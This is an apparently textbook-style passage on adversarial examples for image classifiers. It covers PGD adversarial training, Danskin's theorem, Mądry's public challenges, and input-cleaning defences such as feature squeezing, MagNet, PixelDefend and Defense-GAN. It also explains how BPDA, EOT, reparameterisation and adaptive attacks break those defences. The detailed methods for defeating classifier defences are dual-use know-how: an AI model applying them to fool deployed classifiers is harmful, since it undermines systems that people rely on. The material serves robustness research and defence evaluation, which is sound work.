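Using the gap between the logits instead can also make an attack fail, as Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) show in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. In their example, moving an image right brings one wrong class closer to the correct class's score but never above it, while moving it left lets another wrong class win. PGD moves towards whichever wrong class scores higher at its starting point, so half of all starts fail, and two restarts succeed only 75% of the time. Their attack, MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately towards each wrong class and always succeeds in this example. On a million random linear classifiers with three classes, it broke every input that could be broken, while ordinary PGD with the same number of restarts broke 96.16% of them.

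*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports a similar weakness in deep networks. The accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was between 46.62% and 47.62% under PGD with any one of three losses, but 44.50% when PGD switched between all three during a run. The conjecture about PGD is therefore sensitive to which loss PGD maximises.

### Danskin's theorem

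Once PGD has found a damaging change δ*, the training loop updates the weights as if δ* were fixed. This needs justification, because the worst change itself depends on the weights. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss that any permitted change to one image can cause. A theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s covers the case in which the loss has a continuous gradient with respect to θ and exactly one change δ* reaches the maximum. Then

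∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ loss(θ, x + δ*, y)

The training loop can treat δ* as fixed when computing the gradient, even though δ* changes with the weights. For example, suppose the loss is 2θδ − δ² and the budget is large. The worst change is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ², which has a slope of 2θ. Treating δ as fixed gives a slope of 2δ, which also equals 2θ at the worst change.

Real adversarial training does not meet the theorem's conditions, partly because common network components, such as ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless in practice because the weights almost never land exactly on a kink.

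PGD also finds local maxima instead of the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point, so training lowers the worst loss in that region. This argument does not cover the rest of the permitted set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which a poor attack stalls training. The loss at the starting weight is max(x′, 0)², for an input x′ between −1 and 1. The worst input is x′ = 1, but the loss is flat at zero for all negative inputs. If the attack stops at a negative input, the weight gradient is zero and training cannot proceed.

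The most troublesome condition is that only one change reaches the maximum. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary without it, claiming that a step against the gradient at any maximising change lowers φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) proved the corollary false in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. In the counterexample on Cevher's slides, the loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ reaches the maximum. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so a step against the gradient lowers θ, but moving θ either way from 0 raises |θ|. The original proof shows only that moving the weights along the gradient raises φ. Moving them the other way need not lower φ where φ has a kink, as it does at θ = 0.

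In that example θ is already at its best value, but a step can also do harm when improvement is possible. Suppose that two changes to an image, A and B, are equally damaging at θ = (0, 0), with losses of

A: 1 + 3θ₁ + θ₂ and B: 1 − 3θ₁ + θ₂

If PGD finds A, a small training step moves the weights to (−0.03, −0.01). The loss under A falls to 0.90, but the loss under B rises to 1.08, so the worst loss increases. Lowering θ₂ alone by 0.01 would have reduced both losses to 0.99. Pairs like A and B are probably common, because the restart experiment found many changes that were far apart but had nearly equal losses. That result supports PGD as an attack, but it weakens the theorem's support for PGD as a training method.

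Latorre and colleagues proposed a corrected training direction, which raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10. Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a standard component that rescales the signals between layers. Latorre and colleagues concede that current theory cannot explain why. There is also no general proof that alternating between attack and training converges. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that it may never converge, even for a linear classifier, when the attacker and the classifier each make their best response in turn. The main evidence for PGD training is therefore experimental.

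### Larger networks

A simple boundary that separates two groups of points can still cut through the small boxes of permitted changes around them. Separating the boxes takes a more complicated boundary, so Mądry and colleagues expected robust classification to need larger networks.

On MNIST they began with a tiny network, with two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks could learn to classify unaltered digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. On CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network with a version ten times as wide.

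| Training | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by almost eight percentage points but its accuracy under PGD by only two. The extra width helped far more on the training images, where the average loss under attack fell from 1.11 to 0.0218. The wide network had almost completely learned to resist PGD on those images but still misclassified more than half of the attacked test images, so a lack of capacity was evidently not the main obstacle on CIFAR-10.

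### The reported results

The table shows accuracy for the MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network, both trained against PGD. The transferred examples come from a second network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the same way from different initial weights.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
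| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| PGD, transferred | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The 40-step attack on MNIST used short steps that could move a pixel value by at most 0.4 in total, so a pixel that started 0.3 below its original value could not reach 0.3 above it.

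Transfer attacks, which don't require access to the defended network's weights, work much better when the examples are made on an adversarially trained substitute. Examples made on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network left the defended network about 86% accurate, only slightly below its clean accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory". Later training methods have raised robust accuracy considerably, and RobustBench lists a network that reaches 67.73% at the same perturbation budget.

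### The public challenges

Mądry and colleagues invited others to test the method. They trained a new network for each dataset, published the code and architecture, and kept the weights secret. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images. In late 2017 the organisers released the weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks. The table combines results from *mnist challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) and *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) with a later CIFAR-10 result from Gowal and colleagues.

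| Attack | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer, organisers' best | 96.08% | 63.39% |
| Transfer, best entry | 92.76% | 63.39% |
| White-box, organisers' best | 89.62% | 47.04% |
| White-box, later attacks | 88.00% (2021) | 44.03% (2019) |

Transfer attacks submitted to the challenge disproved the claim that accuracy on MNIST would stay above 95%. The winning entry, AdvGAN, used a neural network to generate the altered digits. Florian Tramèr came second by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the model, which reduced accuracy to 93.54%. On CIFAR-10, nobody beat the organisers' own transfer attack.

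White-box attacks lowered accuracy by a further 1.6 points on MNIST in almost four years and by 3 points on CIFAR-10 in two. Much of this came from better use of PGD. Gowal and colleagues reduced MNIST accuracy to 88.21% just by tuning ordinary PGD, and they found that the usual settings, sign steps of fixed size with cross-entropy, were not the best for any model they tested. The conjecture that gradient-based attacks cannot do much better than PGD has therefore held up fairly well on these two networks, provided that the attacker tunes PGD carefully.

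### Evidence against masked gradients

Small ripples in the loss can make the gradient a poor guide for a one-step attack, but they do much less to stop PGD, which starts at a random point and recomputes the gradient at every step. A network trained against PGD can lower its training loss only by lowering the loss at the points where PGD ends.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this account. Masked gradients often make one-step attacks outperform multi-step ones, or transferred examples outperform those computed on the network itself. Here, 20-step PGD lowered accuracy more than FGSM, white-box PGD lowered it more than transferred PGD, and accuracy fell smoothly as the perturbation budget grew. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* re-examined this defence in 2018, found no sign that it relied on masked gradients, and reported 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10.

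The MNIST network is a less clear case. Its first layer uses only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight, so the layer does little more than compare each pixel with a few thresholds. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a change of 0.3 cannot make a blank pixel look like ink or an inked one look blank. This is real robustness within the ℓ∞ budget, but a thresholded pixel can have a gradient of zero. When Mądry and colleagues switched to an ℓ2 budget, PGD could not find adversarial examples even at a length of 4.5, where the changes could alter what a person sees. An attack that uses only the network's decisions, without gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile than PGD had suggested, because the norm was no longer the one used in training.

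Mądry and colleagues built thresholds and the network's other apparent defences into a model by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD still fooled it on every test image.

### What the "guarantee" covers

Mądry and colleagues write that their methods specify "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary". This is correct for the true adversarial loss, which is the actual maximum of the inner problem. An image can be misclassified only if the network gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, which means a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the true maximum for an image is below this value, no permitted change can make the network misclassify it.

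The average true adversarial loss gives a weaker but useful guarantee. Every image with an adversarial example adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so the share of such images is at most the average divided by 0.693. If the average were 0.07, at least about 90% of the images would have no adversarial example.

PGD reports the highest loss it finds, which, as Gowal and colleagues note, is only a lower bound on the true adversarial loss. The difference between the two can be large for a weaker attack. The wide FGSM-trained network had an average loss of only 0.0056 under FGSM, but PGD fooled it on every test image. PGD is a far better search than FGSM, but when it finds no adversarial example, the conclusion that none exists still depends on the restart experiments and on the failure of later attackers to do much better.

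Low adversarial loss on training images also doesn't guarantee robustness on new ones. If PGD had found the true maxima, the wide PGD-trained network's average training loss of 0.0218 would guarantee that at most about 3% of its training images had adversarial examples. Yet PGD still caused errors on 54.2% of test images. A guarantee for new images would need a low true adversarial loss over the whole population they come from.

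For small networks, an exact search can replace PGD. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes a test on an MNIST network trained by Mądry's method. The test used Reluplex, a program that can prove that no smaller adversarial change exists, and covered ten images and the nine wrong labels for each, under two norms. Even at this scale, some searches ran out of time.

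## Cleaning the input, and attacks through the cleaning step

Adversarial training changes the classifier's weights. Other defences leave the classifier f unchanged and put a cleaning step g in front of it, so that the system outputs f(g(x)) instead of f(x). The cleaning step should barely alter an ordinary image but remove an attacker's changes. In 2017 and 2018 several groups reported accuracies above 90% under attack for such systems. Most of these results depended on attackers who ignored the cleaning step or could not get a useful gradient through it.

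A defender can add the cleaning step g to a classifier f that is already in use, without retraining f or knowing which attack to expect. But f and g together form a new classifier, which can have adversarial examples of its own.

### Coarser images

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the excess. One of their remedies rounds each pixel value to b bits:

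g(x) = round(x·(2ᵇ − 1)) / (2ᵇ − 1)

With b = 1, values below 0.5 become 0 and values above 0.5 become 1. On MNIST this usually removes a change of 0.3, much as the thresholds in Mądry's network do. The other main method, the median filter, removes large changes to isolated pixels by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

Eleven attacks left an undefended CIFAR-10 network with an average accuracy of 2.27%. Rounding pixel values to 4 bits raised this to 44.82% and a 2 × 2 median filter raised it to 77.27%, although the filter also lowered clean accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%. Xu and colleagues did not recommend either defence alone. They pointed out that an attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51. The image would look uniformly grey, but 1-bit rounding would turn it into any black-and-white image the attacker chose.

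They used squeezing to detect attacks instead. Their system classifies the original image and several squeezed versions. For each squeezed version, it adds up the absolute differences between that version's class probabilities and the original's, which gives a total between 0 and 2. It rejects the image if the largest total exceeds a threshold, chosen so that the system rejects about 5% of legitimate images. This caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but only 21% of those made with FGSM on CIFAR-10. The attacker in these tests did not know about the squeezing.

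He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, gave the attacker that knowledge. To defeat rounding, they ran Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack from many random starts and kept the closest image that still fooled the network after rounding. To defeat the median filter, they made the filter part of the network under attack. Every attack in this selection succeeded on all the images:

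| Dataset and squeezer | Average ℓ2 change, with squeezer | Average ℓ2 change, without |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1-bit rounding | 3.86 | 1.38 |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 median filter | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit rounding | 0.945 | 0.214 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median filter | 0.205 | 0.214 |

The median filter gave no protection. Rounding made the attacker use larger changes. On MNIST these had a length of about 3.9, the same as turning 15 pixels from black to white, so He and colleagues were too dismissive in calling them "very small". But their attack ignored the rounding when choosing its direction, so a better attack might need smaller changes. They found that the combined detector was not much stronger than rounding alone. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks, run at stronger settings, also get past the detector with little visible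 distortion.

### Cleaning that is random and hard to differentiate

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested five cleaning steps on ImageNet in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*. Three were simple: averaging predictions over 30 random crops, rounding pixel values to 3 bits, and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. The other two rebuilt the image.

Total-variation denoising keeps a random half of the pixel values and looks for the smoothest image z that agrees with them:

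minimise ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ·TV(z)

Here M is 1 for the values kept and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Image quilting instead builds a new picture from 5 × 5 patches. These come from a database of a million patches cut from clean training images, so the result contains no pixel that the attacker has altered.

Guo and colleagues retrained their networks on cleaned images. Their "grey-box" attacker knew the network's weights but not the cleaning step. Under the DeepFool attack, which repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary, accuracy was 44.69% with total-variation denoising and 34.54% with quilting, compared with 1.84% for a network from Tramèr's ensemble adversarial training. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison favoured cleaning, because the attacker knew everything about the adversarially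 trained network. JPEG compression and rounding did poorly even against the grey-box attacker. Against examples made for an ordinary network, accuracy was about 71% with the best combination of cleaning steps, compared with 75% without an attack.

They concluded that a strong cleaning step should be random and non-differentiable, and they saw it as a weakness of adversarially trained networks that attackers can differentiate them. The inventors of defensive distillation had reasoned similarly when they mistook vanishing gradients for robustness.

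### MagNet and its secret autoencoders

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) cleans images with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. An autoencoder trained only on clean images should reproduce a clean image closely and pull an altered one back towards the clean ones. MagNet rejects an image if it differs too much from its reconstruction or, on CIFAR-10, if the classifier's probabilities for the two differ too much. Otherwise, it passes the reconstruction to the classifier.

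MagNet was over 99% accurate against nine of ten attacks on MNIST and at least 76% accurate against all ten on CIFAR-10, counting rejected adversarial examples as successes. These attackers did not know about the defence. When Meng and Chen attacked the classifier and the autoencoder together, accuracy dropped to almost zero. MagNet also reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 90.6% to 86.8%.

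They considered this unavoidable, because as long as a classifier disagrees with people about some altered images, an attacker who knows all its weights can look for those images. They proposed treating the autoencoder's weights like a cryptographic key, by training eight autoencoders and picking one at random for each image. An attack on any one of the eight then left accuracy at about 81%, which is the average of 0% for the one image in eight that goes to the attacked autoencoder and about 93% for the rest. The scheme works only if attacks on one autoencoder do not transfer to the others.

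Adversarial examples do transfer between autoencoders if the attacker prepares for it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, trained 32 autoencoders and searched for one small change that worked against all of them. Their loss summed the classifier's margin loss behind each autoencoder and added a penalty whenever a detector's score exceeded its threshold. The resulting examples fooled a MagNet system with separately trained autoencoders, which the attack had not used, 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Autoencoders trained on the same images share weaknesses, unlike cryptographic keys, where knowing one does not help an attacker guess another.

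*On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that, at one confidence setting, about 70% of examples from EAD got past MagNet's default version. EAD is an attack that keeps the ℓ1 size of the change to the image small.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked APE-GAN, a similar defence whose cleaning network is trained on FGSM examples, and succeeded every time. The cleaning step moved the altered images further from the originals, increasing the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8.

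### Searching for a more probable image

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, called their approach purification. They trained PixelCNN, a network that estimates the probability of each pixel value from the values before it in reading order. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole image. Adversarial examples turned out to be much less probable than clean images, even when people could hardly see the change. Song and colleagues therefore wanted the most probable image close to the one received:

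maximise p(x*) subject to ‖x* − x‖∞ ≤ ε_defend

An exact search is not feasible, so PixelDefend works through the image one value at a time and picks the most probable value within the limit. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 16 brightness levels, so a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136.

With PixelDefend cleaning its input, an ordinary network reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack tested with a budget of 8/255. An FGSM-trained network reached 70% with a variant of PixelDefend that leaves sufficiently probable images unchanged. Song and colleagues compared this with 32% for multi-step adversarial training, but their version was weak, since Mądry's network had reached 45.8%.

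These figures come from attacks on the classifier alone, without PixelDefend. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the whole system by differentiating through every step of the purification. The gradients vanished, the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals, and generating 100 of them took about ten hours. They also argued that because the classifier and PixelCNN are trained separately, a change that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. They published their code and invited others to attack the defence.

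Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator G turns a short list of random numbers z into an image, and learns to do so by trying to fool a second network that separates generated images from real ones. Given an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂². It takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points and hands the closest generated image to the classifier. If G can produce only clean digits, the attacker's noise cannot survive. (Later purifiers use diffusion models as the generator.)

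One MNIST classifier protected this way was 98.8% accurate under white-box FGSM with a budget of 0.3, and 98.9% under Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack. Samangouei and colleagues attributed this to the search loop, which requires an attacker to backpropagate through all 200 steps.

### Three ways to lose a gradient

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied such defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They coined the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design rather than by the network's training. They described three kinds of obfuscated gradients and an attack technique for each.

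| Kind | Cause | Examples | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | a step has no derivative, or numerical errors spoil it | rounding, JPEG compression, quilting | BPDA |
| Stochastic | the defence makes random choices | random cropping | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding | the gradient passes through a very long computation | PixelDefend, Defense-GAN | reparameterisation or BPDA |

The third kind arises because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a new factor at every step. Over Defense-GAN's 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step would shrink the gradient to less than a billionth of its original size, while a factor of 1.1 would make it almost 200 million times larger.

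A defence can have more than one of these problems. Quilting is both random and non-differentiable, so attacking it calls for both BPDA and EOT.

### Replacing the cleaning step on the way back

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence forward exactly as built, but substitutes something differentiable when computing gradients. For cleaning steps, the substitute can be very simple. By the chain rule,

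∇ₓ loss(f(g(x))) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇ᵤ loss(f(u)), evaluated at u = g(x)

where J(x) is the table of derivatives of g. A good cleaning step changes an image very little, so g(x) ≈ x. The function that leaves x unchanged has the identity matrix as its table of derivatives. Putting this in place of J(x) gives

∇ₓ loss(f(g(x))) ≈ ∇ᵤ loss(f(u)), evaluated at u = g(x)

The attacker cleans the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies it to the uncleaned one.

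Two functions can be close in value and still have very different derivatives. Rounding is close to the identity function, which has a derivative of 1, but the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere. Substituting a derivative of 1 still works because an attack takes many small steps. If g never moves a value by more than e, its average slope between two points a distance d apart differs from 1 by at most 2e/d. The approximation is therefore good over distances much longer than e, though poor over tiny ones.

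Suppose an image has a single pixel, and g rounds it to the nearest of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The classifier gives the wrong answer when its input u is above 0.7, and its loss is 2u², which has a slope of 4u. The pixel starts at 0.55, and the attacker can change it by at most 0.1, in steps of 0.03.

| Steps taken | x | g(x) | True gradient | BPDA gradient | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
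| 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0 | 3 | 1.125 |

An attacker who uses the true gradient never changes the pixel. With BPDA, the loss stays the same for two steps, then jumps when the pixel passes 0.625, because rounding turns a change of 0.09 into one of 0.25. The classifier then gets the image wrong.

The forward pass must keep the real g. Without rounding in the example, the attacker could give the classifier a value of at most 0.65, which it classifies correctly, so the attack would appear to fail. When Athalye and colleagues replaced PixelDefend with a substitute in both the forward and backward passes, the attack did not work at all.

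If g(x) is not close to x, the attacker needs another substitute. Thermometer encoding, one of the defences in the study, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because entry k is 1 when x is greater than k/10. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues used min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), which rises smoothly once x passes k/10. Rounding this number up gives the encoding, although they write that it should be rounded down.

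### Averaging over random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the defence applies a transformation t drawn at random, the attacker tries to raise the average loss over all possible draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[loss(f(t(x)))] = E[∇ₓ loss(f(t(x)))]

An attacker can estimate the average gradient over a defence's random transformations by sampling a few of them at every step. Suppose a defence chooses between two croppings with equal probability, and the loss gradient for one pixel is 3 with the first and −1 with the second. An attacker who relies on a single draw moves the pixel the wrong way half the time. The average gradient is 1, so brightening the pixel raises the average loss.

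One defence in the study enlarged each ImageNet picture by a random amount and padded it with zeros at a random position, which allows about 12,500 combinations. Its inventors tested it against an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% of the images correctly classified, and called a larger attack "computationally impossible". Expectation over transformation (EOT) needs only a new random sample of combinations at each step, and it reduced accuracy to zero. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten trials.

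Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network, also fell to zero accuracy under attack. Its inventors had tested it against an attack that took a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues fixed a division by near-zero numbers that made the gradients explode, then broke the defence by averaging ten gradients at each step.

### Attacking from inside the generator

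Reparameterisation avoids the long computation. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and the cleaning step g leaves the outputs of h unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z). The attacker then needs to differentiate only through f and h.

For Defense-GAN the obvious choice of h is the generator itself. A perfect search for the nearest generated image would return a generated image untouched. Athalye and colleagues therefore looked for adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs:

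minimise ‖G(z) − x‖₂² + c·loss(G(z))

The loss in this attack falls as the classifier favours a wrong answer more strongly. The attack found an adversarial example for every image, in under a minute each. The average ℓ2 change was about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an undefended classifier. A generator trained on clean digits can therefore produce images that a person reads as one digit and the classifier labels as another, which undermines the reasoning behind the defence.

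These examples did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its 200-step search is imperfect and often replaces a generated image with a slightly different one. Athalye and colleagues then attacked it with BPDA and succeeded 45% of the time.

### The nine defences of 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proving it. They found that seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and they report fully circumventing six of these and partly circumventing the seventh, Defense-GAN.

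| Method | Dataset | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% (without adversarial training) |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Guo's input transformations | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2, scaled) | 0% (without adversarial training) |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
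| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% (without adversarial training) |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2, scaled) | 55% (0% in principle) |
| Mądry's adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The papers on three of the methods also proposed combining them with adversarial training, but the table shows each method without it. PixelDefend's 9% comes from a reconstruction of the defence, in which Athalye and colleagues used PixelCNN++, a later version of the network for which trained weights were available. They did not attack the exact combination for which Song's group had reported 70%, but they combined PixelDefend with Mądry's training and found it no more robust than the training alone.

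Defense-GAN's 55% accuracy under attack is an upper bound, and is partly due to the defence's imperfect search. The attack was also allowed large changes. The study equates a scaled distortion of 0.0019 on MNIST with an ℓ2 length of 1.45, so the largest successful changes, at 0.0051, had a length of about 4. Changes of that size can be plainly visible on a digit. "Partly circumvented" is therefore a fair description, although the reparameterised attack gives little reason to expect that a better search would help the defender.

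Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's distances to its nearest neighbours are spread. Its inventors presented it as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence, and they tried to attack it without success. Following the gradient fails because it moves an image relative to its current neighbours, which change as the image moves. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector built on this measure and made high-confidence adversarial examples. The detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

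Cascade adversarial training trains a second network partly on adversarial examples made for a first. Unlike the results claimed for the broken defences, its result held up, because its inventors had tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defence is blocking the attack rather than resisting it.

| Result of the test | Why it is suspicious |
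|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat multi-step attacks | A multi-step attacker can do everything a one-step attacker can, so the longer search must be getting stuck |
| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker has all the black-box attacker's information and more, so the extra information must be misleading |
| An attack with no size limit sometimes fails | With no limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one of another class |
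| Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradients miss | A useful gradient should find them far more easily than chance does |
| A larger budget does not increase success | Every change allowed under the small budget is also allowed under the large one |

Some of these signs were visible in the inventors' own results. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced the accuracy of thermometer encoding with adversarial training to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%. Similarly, one classifier behind Defense-GAN scored 98.8% under white-box FGSM but only 91–93% under FGSM examples made on substitute networks with the same budget of 0.3. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack does not limit the size of the perturbation, yet it failed on nearly all of the MNIST digits behind Defense-GAN.

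A weaker hint comes from PixelDefend's results with an ordinary network, where accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack was 78% whether the budget was 2, 8 or 16 brightness levels. That attack searches for the smallest change that works, so a larger budget may have made no difference. But a tester who sees accuracy stay the same as the budget grows should try an attack that uses the whole budget.

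The absence of these signs does not prove that a defence works. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case of masked gradients.

### The defenders' replies

One reply is that white-box tests demand too much, because few attackers know a system's exact weights. Meng and Chen thought that nobody could stop an attacker who did. Guo's group told Athalye and colleagues that its defence may be stronger if the attacker does not know the details of the quilting. Both points are reasonable, but they don't justify the published results. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing threat model should at least let the attacker know the architecture and training method, and submit queries. Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated MagNet without the cleaning step's weights, although it did use the classifier's.

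Another reply is that attacks through the cleaning step take too long. Song reported ten hours for 100 images. Athalye and colleagues reject any limit on the attacker's computation below several thousand steps, since an adversarial example still exists if it takes ten seconds to find instead of one. BPDA also removed most of the difficulty of attacking Song's defence, because it does not differentiate through the cleaning step.

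The remaining option is to combine cleaning with adversarial training. Xu's group tested this on MNIST with a PGD-trained network, letting the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.4, more than the 0.3 used in training. Accuracy was 14.84% for the PGD-trained network alone, 87.60% for an ordinary network with 1-bit rounding, and 94.21% for the PGD-trained network with rounding. The attacker was unaware of the rounding, so an attack that accounted for it would probably lower the last two figures. Some of the gain is likely to be real, however, because a change of 0.4 cannot push a pure black or white pixel across the rounding threshold of 0.5, whatever the attacker knows. The successful attack on 1-bit rounding by He et al. used an ℓ2 measure, which puts no such limit on a single pixel. The protection depends on MNIST's images being nearly black and white, so it does not carry over to photographs.

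In the study, adding a cleaning or encoding step to adversarial training did not improve accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, and could reduce it. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but this fell to 30% under BPDA, below the 47% of Mądry's network without the encoding. The inventors had generated their training examples with a weak attack designed for the encoded values. The network learned to resist that attack but remained vulnerable to a stronger one, much like networks trained on one-step examples.

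## How defences are tested

Many of the defences described so far looked strong because their inventors tested them with attacks built for other classifiers. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Almost no inventors of new defences reported results for such an attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry examined thirteen defences to see whether they had improved along with the tests, and found every one much less robust than its inventors had reported.

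### Why borrowed attacks mislead

Almost all thirteen groups had tried an adaptive attack, but many had reused one that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. For example, BPDA with the identity function gets past a cleaning step that barely alters the image. If a defence spoils its gradients somewhere else, the same attack fails, but this is not evidence that the defence is robust. Tramèr's group suspected that earlier papers had encouraged this habit by presenting only the final, successful attack, so they described their own work from the first reading of each paper, including the failed attempts.

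Their attacks needed no new techniques. They stay as close as possible to plain gradient descent and are simpler than those the defences' inventors had used. Much of the effort went into finding a consistent loss, where a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy isn't consistent. It can be higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one, so even a perfect optimiser can miss an adversarial example.

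Tramèr's group chose thirteen defences from papers at three leading conferences, each paper illustrating a different idea, and all thirteen failed. Because the papers were selected this way, the result does not give a failure rate for all defences, but the group did report on every defence it chose, whatever the result. Twelve of the thirteen teams that developed the defences accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

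### k-Winners-Take-All

A k-Winners-Take-All (k-WTA) network keeps the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. In the version tested, k was a tenth of the layer's outputs. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the logits jump. The inventors wanted this effect because it makes gradients useless to an attacker. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, they reported 13.1% accuracy under attack with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training.

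Tramèr's group noticed that the defence's inventors had run their attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts, and that their black-box tests had relied on transfer, which means using adversarial examples made on another network. Transfer attacks are often weak because two separately trained networks of the same design can differ greatly internally. The group suspected that an attack querying the defended network directly would do better.

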